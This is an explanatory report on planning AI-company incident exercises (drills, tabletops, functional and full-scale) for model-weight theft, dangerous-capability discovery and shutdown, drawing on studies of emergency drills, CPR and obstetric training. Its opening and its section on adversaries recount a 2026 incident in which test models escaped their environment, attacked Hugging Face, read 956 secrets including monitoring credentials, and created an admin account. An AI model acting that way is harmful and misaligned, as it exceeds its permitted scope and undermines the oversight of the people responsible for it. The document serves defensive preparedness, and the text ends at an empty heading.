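# Designing AI incident drills and tabletop exercises: what research on emergency drills shows

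## What emergency exercises are and which AI incidents they can rehearse

An emergency exercise is a planned rehearsal of a crisis. Schools, hospitals, offices and armed forces have long held them, and researchers have studied fire, lockdown and active-shooter drills for decades. Companies that build advanced AI models face newer kinds of emergencies. Someone may steal a copy of a model, a test may show that a model has a dangerous ability, or staff may need to switch a model off quickly. Some companies have begun to rehearse these events.

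One emergency of this kind took place in July 2026 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. As Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff did not notice this at once. According to OpenAI's later technical report, a monitoring tool flagged odd account activity inside the company's own systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but nothing yet linked the alert to the break-in that Hugging Face had made public three days earlier. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) had read 956 stored secrets, including keys and login credentials, and had created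 an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

The people on duty had to work out what was happening and who could order the tests to stop. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests that staff were unsure about this in July. The right kind of exercise might have exposed that uncertainty beforehand.

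### Four kinds of exercise

The usual American terms for emergency exercises come from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose standard for planning them is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). FEMA's *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020) announced the current version and recommended it to the "whole community", which in the standard includes businesses as well as public agencies. HSEEP divides its seven types of exercise into those that people talk through and those that they act out, and four of the seven matter here.

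In a drill, people practice a single procedure that they would carry out in a real emergency. At an AI company, an engineer might revoke an access key while a colleague times the work. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their decisions in an invented emergency, with someone guiding the discussion, and don't touch real systems. The head of security, a lawyer and the chief executive might argue about when to call the police. In a functional exercise, teams respond to a simulated event using their real tools and channels. Alerts appear on the usual screens and staff telephone one another, but planners play the police or the cloud provider. In a full-scale exercise, staff and outside agencies use their equipment and respond as they would in the real event, so the company might actually take a model offline while real agency officials join the call.

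HSEEP gives no prices, but it describes full-scale exercises as typically the most complex and resource-intensive type. The limits in the table follow mostly from the definitions.

| Kind | Main costs | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | A short interruption for a few people | Whether one procedure works, and how fast | Whether anyone would decide to use the procedure |
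| Tabletop | An experienced facilitator and senior people's time | Whether people know their roles, and whether the plan has holes | Whether the tools work, and how long each step takes |
| Functional | Longer planning, staff to run the simulation, observers | Decisions and coordination in real time | Steps that planners only simulate, and the conduct of absent agencies |
| Full-scale | All of the above, plus outside agencies, safety measures and disrupted work | The whole response at once | Many variations on the event, since few organisations can afford to repeat it often |

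A tabletop can be very short. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) mentions six tabletops that other researchers held for 90 decision-makers on ransomware, malicious software that locks files and demands money to unlock them. The sessions lasted 20 to 70 minutes, and the participants found them valuable but too short.

Success in one kind of exercise is weak evidence of success in another. Gwynne, Boyce and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Egress Drills*, list nine levels at which an evacuation drill can work. They start with a single act, such as using a fire extinguisher, and go up through one person's role, a team, several teams together and a whole building to an incident that involves several agencies and sites. Results at one level, they warn, do not easily carry over to another. An engineer who revokes a key in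 two minutes has shown nothing about whether the security and research teams would agree to halt a training run. (Fire-safety researchers also use "drill" more loosely than HSEEP does, for the evacuation of a whole building.)

HSEEP recommends a series of exercises that grow more complex, and it notes that a drill needs clearly defined procedures already in place. Model theft and misbehaviour by models fall largely outside existing incident response plans, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda by researchers at the security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and other organisations. An AI company with no procedure for such an incident would have to start with a tabletop exercise, use the discussion to write the procedure, and then drill it.

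### The parts of an exercise

Planning begins with an objective, which states what the organisation wants to find out or improve. Under HSEEP, objectives should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, the staff of a fictional city must issue a public alert about a hazardous material spill within 15 minutes of the first notice, in line with the city's emergency plan. An AI company's objective could be that, within a given number of minutes of a theft alert, the engineer on call cuts the suspect account's access to the model weights and informs the head of security. The right time limit would depend on how quickly a thief could copy the files.

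Planners choose the scenario only after that. The scenario is the invented course of events that the players face, and it should be plausible, challenging and technically consistent. Vykopal and colleagues, who ran 25 cybersecurity tabletops for 743 trainees between October 2024 and March 2026, found that designers who relied on intuition tended to pick topics that interested them and to miss gaps in the trainees' skills. Their exercises ran without technical trouble but had little effect.

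Planners move the scenario along with injects, which are pieces of new information that players receive during the exercise. An inject might be an email, an alert from a detection system, a report from a trusted organisation or a breaking news story. Some injects require immediate work, such as writing a situation report for management, while others contain a detail that becomes useful only later. Injects let planners fit an incident of several weeks into a few hours.

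For exercises that people act out, planners keep the injects in a timed list. In the HSEEP format, each entry records the supposed sender, the recipient, the message, the expected response and the objective the inject serves. If the players miss an important step, the staff can send a "contingency inject" to give them another chance to take it.

Players discuss or carry out their own jobs in the scenario. In a tabletop, a facilitator leads the discussion, keeps it on the objectives and encourages quiet players to speak. Functional and full-scale exercises instead have controllers, who deliver the injects, manage the pace and watch for danger. Some controllers speak for organisations that are not taking part. Evaluators take notes on a prepared form. They should know the work they are watching, because somebody who has never run a computing cluster will probably not notice that an engineer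 has isolated the wrong part of it.

HSEEP also has rules for keeping an exercise separate from real events. Planners who know the scenario act as "trusted agents" and keep it from the players. Documents and messages are clearly marked as part of the exercise. The planners also need a way to stop the exercise if a real emergency interrupts, which could easily happen to a security team that deals with attempted intrusions every week.

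Right after play ends, the players hold a "hotwash", a discussion of what went well and badly. In HSEEP, a "debrief" is a separate meeting of controllers, facilitators and evaluators, although many writers use the word for both. Notes from these meetings go into the after-action report, which describes what the exercise showed and what the organisation will change. An accompanying improvement plan gives each correction an owner and a deadline.

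### Training people and assessing them

An organisation may hold an exercise to teach people, or to find out how well they and their plan already perform. HSEEP lists both among the purposes of a drill. Gwynne, Amos and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Future of Evacuation Drills* that a drill cannot both train and assess without "significant effort, care and resources", which organisers often lack or do not apply. Assessment needs observers on the spot or equipment that records what people do. Training needs a debriefing or some other way to help people learn from what they did.

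Apart from the cost, teaching players and evaluating them in the same exercise can conflict. A contingency inject, which is a hint from a controller, helps players learn and lets them practise the steps that follow, but the evaluator then can't know whether they would have got there alone. If the evaluator instead stays silent while a team follows a false lead for an hour, the result shows what the team can do without help, but the team has spent that hour practising a mistake.

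Gwynne and colleagues present their view as a contention, not a trial result, in a project that consulted 30 experts from five countries. The view is still plausible, and it matters because researchers know more about some uses of drills than others. The 2017 article by Gwynne and colleagues judged that researchers had reasonable practice in using drills to assess evacuees, but understood much less about whether drills made anyone better at evacuating. An AI company whose exercise goes smoothly therefore has some evidence about its readiness on that day, but less reason to believe that the exercise improved anything. The simplest remedy is to decide the purpose in advance, perhaps with a coached session first and an unaided one on a different scenario some months later.

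### Three incidents an AI company could rehearse

**Theft of model weights.** Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Gekker and colleagues warn that a single insider could steal years of research in minutes. Security staff would have to establish whether a copy had left the organization, and infrastructure engineers would have to close the route it took, perhaps by shutting down systems that customers were using. Lawyers and executives would decide whom to tell, including the police and the government. These steps can't recover the copy, so much of the work after a completed theft is warning people and preventing a second one.

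An exercise can rehearse the **discovery of a dangerous capability**. In this kind of incident, a company's own researchers test a model and find that it can do something that could cause grave harm, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. Companies define in advance the levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. The first sign may be a test score that two competent researchers read differently. The testers have to report it, safety specialists have to judge it, and executives have to act on it, possibly days before a planned release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models' capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership, while a committee of the board oversees safety and security. Each handover can take time or lose information, and an exercise can measure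 the delay and the loss.

In a **pause or shutdown**, the company stops training a model or withdraws a finished one from use. Someone with the authority must give the order, engineers must find and stop every running copy, and product staff must deal with customers who depended on it. In the July incident, OpenAI recorded that all work with the family of research models had been shut down by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another saved version from the same family, which staff had found in light use. That model was for internal research only, and a public one would have been harder to withdraw. Gekker and colleagues stress that someone must have clear authority to take such disruptive steps, and propose tabletop and practical exercises to settle who.

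These three incidents can happen together. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model may order a pause, and news of the ability may make the model's weights more attractive to a thief. Participants will probably learn more from a first exercise if it covers only one of the three.

### What evidence from schools and offices can offer

Studies of emergency drills can show whether practice leads people to carry out the steps of a procedure correctly, how soon they forget them, whether repeated alarms dull their response, and whether frightening rehearsals harm them. Much of this probably holds whether the step is locking a door or revoking an access key. But fire drills can't show an AI company how to respond to the theft of a model.

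Gwynne and colleagues found little research on whether fire drills improve the performance of the people who evacuate, at any of their nine levels. They point out that researchers can compare a pilot's performance in a flight simulator with the same pilot's performance in the air, at least on routine flights. Evacuation researchers seldom have such a comparison, and AI companies have even less evidence to use because they have had few real incidents. Gwynne and colleagues also note in the 2020 paper that organisers often excuse staff with critical duties from evacuation drills. In an AI company, those staff would be the engineers who can stop a model.

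Much of the research concerns children in schools, who follow a teacher's instructions and have little say in whether they take part. AI company staff are adults with professional duties, who can agree to an exercise beforehand and object to it afterwards. They may worry less about the imagined danger than about looking incompetent in front of a manager. Findings on children's fear or learning therefore need particular care when applied to AI companies. Evidence from offices and hospitals comes from more similar settings.

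A larger difference between fire drills and AI incidents is how much judgement they require. In most fire drills, people already know that they should leave the building. An executive who hears of a possible theft must decide whether thin evidence justifies cutting off paying customers, and may be wrong either way. Large exercises do not necessarily prepare people for such decisions. Gwynne and colleagues describe a study by Berlin and Carlström of 19 joint exercises for emergency services. The exercises followed tightly controlled scripts, and participants carried out simple actions they already knew, did not feel tested, and had few chances to fail and learn from it. A tight script can be useful for preventing injuries or ensuring that a particular procedure is practised, but a company that wants to rehearse a hard decision has to leave participants free to choose badly.

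AI incidents can also involve an opponent who, unlike a fire, might study the response plan. Gekker and colleagues point to North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get technology jobs in the United States, and to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. An insider invited to a tabletop exercise on weight theft would learn which alerts the company trusts and how long it takes to react. The usual precautions, such as trusted agents and restricted documents, help against a human spy only if the planners have chosen the right people to trust. AI models may also be able to watch an exercise. OpenAI found credentials for its own security monitoring tool among the 956 secrets that AI agents read on 19 July.

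## How practice builds a skill and whether it holds in a real emergency

A drill helps in an emergency only if people learn the procedure, remember it for months or years, and use it under pressure. Researchers can study learning and forgetting with ordinary experiments. It is much harder to study whether people use the procedure in a real emergency, because emergencies are rare and researchers can't assign them at random to trained and untrained people.

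### Learning the steps

The largest American study of lockdown drills began in the schools of Syracuse, New York, in autumn 2018, after the February shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida. *Lockdown Drills* (Schildkraut, 2022) describes the first four years, in which Schildkraut and her team studied 288 drills in a district of 30 schools and more than 21,000 students. In a lockdown, the people in each room lock the door, turn off the lights, move out of sight of the interior windows and keep silent. They ignore anyone who knocks, because staff or police who need to get in have keys.

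Each drill began with the principal reading a prepared announcement over the intercom. Staff repeated it by radio for anyone out of range of a loudspeaker. Researchers and school security officers then went to every room, checked the lock and the lights, looked for anyone in view, listened for noise, knocked on the door, and recorded each result on a form. Afterwards, the people in the building could discuss the drill and ask questions. The researchers gave each school its results and checked the next drill for the same mistakes.

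This method measures procedural integrity, the share of a procedure's steps that people carry out correctly. At the first drill, before any instruction, people locked a high proportion of the doors but did worse on the other steps. Performance on those steps improved significantly at the second drill, after everyone had received training, and stayed high for the next three years. The share of rooms in which people did everything correctly nearly doubled between the first and second drills and kept rising.

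A perfect room is a demanding standard, because one whispering child keeps a room from meeting it. Completing a long procedure without an error is hard for the same reason. If engineers carry out each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time, and errors on different steps are independent, they will complete all ten without an error only about 60% of the time. A company that looks only at the average success rate per step could miss how often engineers make an error somewhere in the procedure.

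The Syracuse results do not show how much of the improvement came from drilling. Schildkraut distinguishes training, which explains the steps and the reasons for them, from drills, which let people practise. By the second drill, the students and teachers had received the training and had also completed and discussed one drill. The team compared later drills with earlier ones in the same district, so the results support instruction, practice and feedback in combination.

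Two smaller studies that Schildkraut describes used a similar combination with children. In one, researchers explained the procedure to pupils in the fourth to sixth grades, demonstrated it and let them practise with feedback. Every child then moved to the safe part of the room during the drill, and the children became quieter but could not stay silent throughout. In the other, kindergarten children learned to complete six of seven steps correctly within seven sessions, but they too found silence the hardest part. It is probably easier to teach people to do something than to refrain from something for a long time. An AI company may have the same difficulty if it asks staff not to discuss an investigation on a chat system that an intruder might be reading.

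Both studies lasted from a single day to a few weeks, so they give little evidence of how long people remember what they practised. The Syracuse project ran for much longer, and by 2023 Schildkraut and her team had data from more than 500 drills. People had generally kept or improved their skills, but they did worse on some steps in the first drill of each school year and recovered in the drills that followed. (New York requires four lockdown drills a year.) Schildkraut attributes the decline to the lack of practice over the summer, but new pupils and teachers also arrive in the autumn and may have made some of the mistakes. The distinction matters to a company because staff who have forgotten steps need a refresher, while a new engineer needs instruction before the first night on call, regardless of when the next drill is.

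### How quickly a skill fades

The best measurements of skill decay come from cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which a rescuer presses on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped and may also push air into the lungs. Training manikins can record the depth and speed of every compression, so researchers don't have to rely on an observer's judgment.

Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, randomly assigned people to practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. In each session, participants did CPR for two minutes at a time, with a visual display and a coach to correct them, until they reached an "excellent" standard or had made three attempts. The standard required at least 90% of compressions to be 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute, with the chest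 rising fully after each one.

After a year, 58% of the people who practised monthly could meet this standard, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% of those who practised every six months and 15% of those who practised once a year. The analysis covered 167 people, and the monthly group's lead over each of the other groups was statistically significant. But the monthly group also practised about twelve times as much as the yearly group, so the trial cannot separate the effect of practising more often from the effect of practising more in total.

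In *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020) gave every nursing student four sessions, spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. Of the 475 students who enrolled, 396 finished. All of them already held a certificate in basic life support, yet in every group the average score for compressions at the first test was below the pass mark of 75%. At the start of the fourth session, students who had practised on consecutive days averaged 90% for compressions, and those who had practised every three months averaged 81%. The gap was wider for breaths, at 88% against 68%.

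These results favour holding practice sessions close together for beginners, who can then correct a mistake before they forget it. They do not show that a skill learned in four days will last a year, because the daily group took the final test one day after its last practice, while the quarterly group waited three months. A company could reasonably conclude from the two trials that it should teach a new procedure in several sessions within a few days or weeks, and then hold short refreshers.

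The evidence is less clear on how far apart the refreshers can be. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between practising every three months and every six, and suggested that six months may be enough. This fits the earlier trial, in which those two groups also had similar results and only the monthly group did clearly better. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies and found that people generally retained more from spaced training than from a single session, although the studies varied widely and many had weaknesses that could bias the results. According to *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of training in CPR for children, as little as two minutes of practice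 a month can help, but frequent sessions can lead many people to drop out.

An invented example shows how much the interval between drills could matter. Suppose a drill brings some gain in skill, half of whatever remains disappears every six months, and each new drill restores the full gain. After *t* months, the share left is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/6. By the next session, 25% of the gain remains with a yearly drill and 71% with a quarterly one. An emergency may come at any time, so the average over the whole interval is also useful.

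| Time between drills | Share of the gain left just before the next drill | Average share over the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89% | 94% |
| 3 months | 71% | 85% |
| 6 months | 50% | 72% |
| 12 months | 25% | 54% |

If a team carried out 60% of the steps correctly before training and all of them straight afterwards, its score would fall to 70% by the next drill if drills were yearly, but only to 88% if they were quarterly. In this example, most of the benefit comes from moving from yearly to quarterly drills. Moving from quarterly to monthly triples the number of drills and raises the average share of steps carried out correctly by about nine percentage points.

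Real forgetting is less regular. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method*, a paper on training nursing interns, cites a study of 205 medical students who had learned CPR. Their average retention was 90% one month after the course, 74% after 18 months, 62% after 30 months and 61% after 42 months. They lost ten points in the first month and only one in the last year. In the invented example, an eighth of the gain would be left after 18 months. The percentages may not measure quite the same thing, but the students' results suggest that a constant six-month half-life overstates forgetting over long periods and perhaps understates it in the first weeks.

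CPR results are also hard to apply to an AI company because rescuers have to perform CPR from memory and with their hands, while an engineer who revokes an access key can usually read the instructions. The engineer is more likely to forget where the instructions are, who has to approve the step and what it will break. Software changes can also make the instructions out of date, even if the engineer remembers them. A company could measure how quickly these skills fade by giving the same timed drill to different groups of engineers one, three and six months after training. Until it has those results, a quarterly drill for the most urgent steps is a reasonable guess, with an extra one after any large change to the tools.

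### Real evacuations and real shootings

Skill transfer is the use of a practised skill in a real event or in a situation that differs from the practice. The most direct way to look for it is to compare drills with emergencies in the same kind of building. *Where Drills Differ from Evacuations* (Kinateder, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compared records of 93 planned drills and 23 unplanned evacuations in Canadian office buildings over four years. The drills and unplanned evacuations differed in frequency, timing and outcome, including reported total evacuation time, which was also related to the reported number of occupants.

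An office manager should therefore be careful about using a drill time to predict how long a real evacuation will take, especially if many people work from home on the day of the drill. The comparison does not show whether drills improve evacuations, which would require comparing people who had drilled with similar people who had not. Kinateder and colleagues acknowledge that records of both kinds of event are often incomplete and unreliable.

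Gwynne and colleagues (2020) suggest that even a well-designed evacuation drill resembles a real emergency mainly in the early stages, before the danger has developed far or reached many people. If they are right, a drill should be most useful for getting people to start evacuating. In an AI incident, the first steps after an alert are probably also the most predictable, and the later ones depend more on what the intruder or the model has done.

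After a bomb attack on the World Trade Center in New York in 1993, the buildings' managers held fire drills with the city's fire department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that investigated the disaster of 11 September 2001, found that two-thirds of the occupants who survived that day had taken part in recent fire drills, and listed this among the factors that had helped to save lives.

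The finding that two-thirds of survivors had taken part in drills is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves out the people who died. If two-thirds of them had also taken part, the figure would show no benefit. Many of those who died were trapped above the fires with no way down, so knowing the procedure could not have helped them escape.

What people did in the drills also matters. In *Federal Investigation of the Evacuation of the World Trade Center*, Averill, Mileti and colleagues looked separately at how long people delayed before starting to leave and how long they spent on the stairs per floor. A drill in which people gather in a corridor and listen to a fire warden might shorten the delay, since they would know where the staircase was and who was in charge. It would not prepare them to walk down dozens of floors in a crowd. Similarly, an engineer who says "I would shut down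 the cluster" in a tabletop exercise has practised making the decision but not carrying it out.

*Can School Lockdowns Save Lives?* (Schildkraut, Greene-Colozzi and colleagues, 2023) examined both lockdown drills and 498 attempted and completed mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. The shootings involved 561 sites, 93 of them schools. Schools that locked down had 60% fewer people killed or injured than schools that did not, and 79% fewer victims pronounced dead at the scene. At other sites, such as workplaces, shopping centres and places of worship, lockdowns were associated with 38% fewer casualties and 37% fewer deaths at the scene.

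These are correlations, and they might exaggerate the effect. If a teacher sees a gunman in the car park, people can lock their doors before he fires, whereas a gunman who opens fire without warning in a full canteen may hit many people before anyone can lock anything. Lockdowns could therefore be associated with fewer casualties even if locks gave no protection. Lockdown drills also became common after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, so the schools that locked down may mostly be recent cases, and changes in policing and emergency medicine over the same decades could also have affected casualties.

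Even so, a locked door could plausibly help. The attackers at Columbine controlled the school for 50 minutes and never tried to get through a locked door. Schildkraut counts only three school shootings in which anyone died behind a locked door, and the lock did not fail in any of them. At Red Lake High School in Minnesota in 2005, for example, the gunman shot at the lock, which held, and then got in by shooting out the window beside the door.

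The larger gap in the argument is that nobody has measured how much more likely drilled people are to lock down when someone is shooting. The Syracuse figures show that people can learn the procedure and perform it in a drill. The casualty figures support lockdown as a procedure, but they don't show that drills led people to use it. Hundreds of people at Columbine locked themselves in although the school had no formal procedure for an intruder, and some of the workplaces and shops where people locked down had probably never held a drill.

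Similarly, an AI company can test on an ordinary day whether revoking a key stops a copy in progress, and use a drill to check whether engineers revoke the key correctly. Success at both makes a good response to a theft more likely, but it doesn't show whether an engineer will recognise the theft and feel entitled to act.

### Emergencies in childbirth

Hospitals have better evidence, because some emergencies that any one midwife rarely sees happen often enough in a large maternity unit for researchers to count. One is shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck behind the mother's pelvic bone after the head has come out. Staff have a few minutes to free it, using a set of recognised manoeuvres. If they pull too hard, they can damage the brachial plexus, the nerves that run from the baby's neck into the arm.

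Southmead Hospital in Bristol, England, began a one-day training course for obstetric emergencies in 2000. Staff of different professions trained together, and the course included a 30-minute practical session on shoulder dystocia. *Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (Crofts, Lenguerrand and colleagues, 2016) compared the four years before the course with two later periods. The last column of the table combines its injury counts with the numbers of births from *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the same course.

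| Period | Cases of shoulder dystocia | Staff used a recognised manoeuvre | Babies with nerve injury at birth | Injuries per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–99, before training | 324 | 46.3% | 24 (7.4%) | 1.5 |
| 2001–04, early training | 262 | 92% | 6 (2.3%) | 0.5 |
| 2009–12, late training | 562 | 99.8% | 7 (1.3%) | 0.4 |

None of the 562 babies in the last period had an injury that lasted more than a year. This is about as close as research on emergency training comes to showing that a course leads people to act correctly in real emergencies and that this reduces harm.

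The number of recorded cases more than doubled between the second period and the third. Trained staff may have begun to record milder cases, and that would lower the percentage of injured babies without protecting anyone. Injuries per 1,000 births avoid the problem. They fell by about 70% between the first two periods and hardly changed after that, so the early improvement looks real, while much of the later fall from 2.3% to 1.3% may come from the larger number of recorded cases. (Papageorgiou and colleagues list more injuries for the same three periods, 39, 10 and 8, but those counts also fall steeply.)

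Other hospitals have reported similar changes. In Helsinki, where doctors and midwives had a three-hour simulation session every week, the share of shoulder dystocia cases that ended in permanent nerve injury fell from 43.5% to 6.0%, according to a summary on the medical news site MDedge. The two hospitals almost certainly counted different kinds of case, because Helsinki's starting figure is far higher than Bristol's 7.4%, which covered injuries of any duration.

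These are all before-and-after comparisons, and a hospital can change in many ways over a decade. A Scottish trial of the same course, *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, 2019), was a stronger test. Its 12 maternity units started the training at different times in a random order, so units still waiting served as a comparison. The main measure was the share of full-term babies who scored below 7 out of 10 on the Apgar scale, which rates a newborn's condition, five minutes after birth. That share had fallen from 0.86% to 0.44% after training in Bristol, but in Scotland it rose from 1.32% to 1.59%, across 87,204 births.

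Outcomes may have been getting worse for other reasons, so the rise does not show that the training did harm. After adjusting for the trend over time, Lenguerrand and colleagues estimated that the odds of a low score were 21% lower with training, but the range of uncertainty just included no effect. Some units had started earlier or later than planned, and two never started. When the researchers used the actual starting dates, the difference disappeared. The analysis based on planned starting dates keeps the advantage of the random order, and its result is compatible with a modest benefit. The analysis based on actual dates is closer to what the units did, but units that kept to the schedule may have differed from those that did not. Lenguerrand and colleagues concluded that the training, as the units carried it out, had no effect on low Apgar scores.

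The Scottish units did not all teach the same thing. Papageorgiou and colleagues report that some left out core sessions, several programmes had no practice for shoulder dystocia, and nobody could establish what share of the staff had attended. The trial also measured Apgar scores, not nerve injuries, so it does not directly contradict the most striking Bristol result. Papageorgiou and colleagues conclude that the course works if hospitals use the original materials and train staff of all professions together every year.

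They may be right, but the argument is a little too convenient. If every failure is blamed on bad implementation, no trial could count against the course. Most organisations that adopt an exercise programme will also resemble the Scottish units more than the hospital that invented it. They'll buy the materials, drop the sessions that don't fit the timetable and train whoever is free. An AI company that copies another company's exercise should expect the same unless someone checks who attended and what they practised.

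Dutch researchers ran another randomised trial, with 24 maternity units and 28,657 women (Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues, 2017, *Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome*). Half of the units sent staff for one day of team training at a simulation centre. The overall complication rate did not change. Injuries from shoulder dystocia fell by about half, which supports the Bristol result, but this was one of several separate outcomes, and the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction to almost none.

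The same trial gives a rare hint, from real emergencies, that skills decay after training. In *Does the effect of one-day simulation team training in obstetric emergencies decline*, van de Ven, Fransen and colleagues (2017) divided the year after training into quarters. Trained units had significantly fewer shoulder dystocia injuries than untrained units only in the first quarter (0.06% of births against 0.26%). The researchers recommend repeating the training every three months, but the evidence for that interval is weak because they divided up the data after the trial, few injuries occurred in any one quarter, and complication rates did not differ significantly between quarters.

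The results are less encouraging for hospital emergencies in general. Papageorgiou and colleagues cite a review of 11 randomised trials, with about 2,000 health workers, by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The reviewers concluded, with low certainty, that interactive emergency training may make little or no difference to survival. Practice seems to help most when staff can recognise the emergency quickly and there are known actions that work, as with a trapped shoulder.

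### When the emergency departs from the plan

Unlike a trapped shoulder, which looks much the same each time, many emergencies vary, and people who have practised one response might follow it even when it no longer fits. Two groups of schoolchildren faced this problem when a tsunami struck north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011.

Schools in the city of Kamaishi had been preparing for a tsunami for years, at first with little success. According to *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*, from the Consulate-General of Japan in Atlanta, the city's education board began working with Toshitaka Katada, a professor at Gunma University, in 2004. When an earthquake near the Kuril Islands in 2006 gave pupils reason to evacuate, fewer than 10% did. The schools then revised their plans and set aside about ten hours a year for lessons on disasters.

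Kamaishi East Junior High School taught its pupils much more than an evacuation route. *Students credit survival to disaster preparedness drills* (The Japan Times, 2011) reports that they read about the tsunami of 1896, drew their own map of dangerous places, learned first aid and held several earthquake drills. They also practised evacuating with younger children from the neighbouring elementary school. Highlighting Japan (2013), a government magazine, described the aim as turning pupils "from the saved into the saver".

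On the day, the earthquake disabled the junior high school's intercom. Katada recounted in the magazine Wedge that the pupils left for the designated evacuation area without waiting for an order. The elementary school children followed, as they had in the drills. But the tsunami was coming much further inland than the official hazard map had predicted. According to a poster by the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, an American group that promotes tsunami safety, the pupils judged the first refuge unsafe and went on to a second, then judged that unsafe too and went further inland. The older pupils helped the younger ones. The water destroyed both schools, but everyone in the group survived.

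Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki had no tsunami plan and did not practise evacuating, according to the same poster. After the earthquake, teachers kept the children at the school, although high ground was very close by. The tsunami killed 74 of the school's 108 pupils and ten of its eleven teachers, according to the encyclopedia article *Okawa Elementary School*.

The strong contrast between Kamaishi and Okawa cannot show which part of Kamaishi's preparation saved the children. Kamaishi's pupils had both drills and lessons, while Okawa's had no tsunami drills and apparently little other preparation. People also chose to write about these two schools because the outcomes were so extreme. A better comparison would include schools that had only drilled a fixed route and schools that had only taught the lessons.

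The first stage of the Kamaishi evacuation followed the drill closely. The pupils knew where to go, whom to take with them and that they should leave quickly, so the broken intercom did not delay them. The next two stages departed from the drill. Children who had learned only to reach the designated refuge would have followed the drill correctly and then stayed in a place that turned out to be unsafe. The Kamaishi pupils had learned what the refuge was for. One later recalled, in the news report *Tsunami drills paid off for hundreds of children*, that they had always been told to head for higher ground.

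According to the same report, the pupils started running again when they heard someone shout "Tsunami!", so they were probably not acting on their own judgement alone. The case still counts against the worry that drilling a routine necessarily makes people rigid, because several hundred children began moving by following the routine and, when it ended, kept moving by following a simple principle.

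Highlighting Japan also reports that many parents in Kamaishi escaped because they trusted their children to evacuate by themselves and did not go looking for them. The same kind of trust could save time in a company. If the head of security knows that the research team has practised stopping its own jobs, she can start closing the route to the model weights without first calling to check.

### Fixed steps and judgement

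An AI company can draw fairly firm conclusions about training people in fixed steps, such as revoking a key, isolating a server or reaching the right person at night. People learn such steps through explanation, practice and correction, and they forget some of them within months. A few sessions close together, followed by short refreshers, should work better than one long course a year. The company should record who has practised which step, because a programme that misses half the people on call, or leaves out the hardest step, may achieve no more than the Scottish training did. Newcomers should practise the steps before they go on call.

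The evidence on judgement is much weaker. None of the studies of lockdowns, evacuations or CPR tested whether practice helps people make decisions with little information, as an executive must after hearing of a possible theft. Papageorgiou and colleagues describe the closest study, in which 19 six-person hospital teams each treated a simulated case of eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that causes seizures. Teams that gave the right drug within ten minutes tended to declare the emergency aloud earlier and to use more closed-loop communication, in which the person who receives an instruction confirms it and reports when it is done. Members' knowledge and manual skill made no measurable difference to the team's speed.

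The study covered only nineteen teams and a simulated case, and clear talk may be a result of a team's skill rather than a cause of it. But the habits take almost no effort to practise. In a functional exercise, the incident lead could say, "I am treating this as a theft of model weights", and the engineer could repeat the instruction to close an account and report back once it is closed. An observer can easily note the time of each statement. If twenty minutes pass between the first convincing alert and anyone naming the emergency, the team has found a delay that practice with access keys would not remove.

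The Kamaishi case suggests how to go further, although a single case can't prove that the method works. Planners can teach the purpose of each step along with the step, then write a scenario in which the step is not enough. For example, the procedure might tell the on-call engineer to disable a suspicious account. After the engineer does so, the next inject shows that files are still leaving through a second account. An engineer who knows that the purpose is to stop the copying will look for the other route, but one who has learned only the procedure may report that it is complete. A second version could make the executive who gives approval unreachable, much as the earthquake silenced the school's intercom.

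Before either exercise, the company has to decide what the engineer may do without approval. The pupils in Kamaishi had learned not to wait for an order. An engineer who lacks that permission and could cut off paying customers by mistake will probably wait, and repeating the exercise will only reinforce the waiting.

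## How realistic an exercise needs to be

Fidelity, the degree to which an exercise resembles the real event, covers several separate properties, and planners can add one without the others. An exercise can expose a missing permission only if the players have the same permissions in it that they have at work. A siren and an actor playing a reporter would make the exercise feel more like a crisis, but they would not help expose the missing permission.

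An exercise can be realistic in three ways. It can look and sound like the event, as when players watch a mock news broadcast. It can give people their real tasks and tools, such as the console they would use to revoke an access key. It can also put them under real pressure, for example by having the chief executive listen to the call. *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation based training* recommends that medical teachers replace the term "fidelity" with "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment", and give more weight to the second. Neither term covers pressure, and most of the evidence on pressure comes from policing.

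### Looks and sounds

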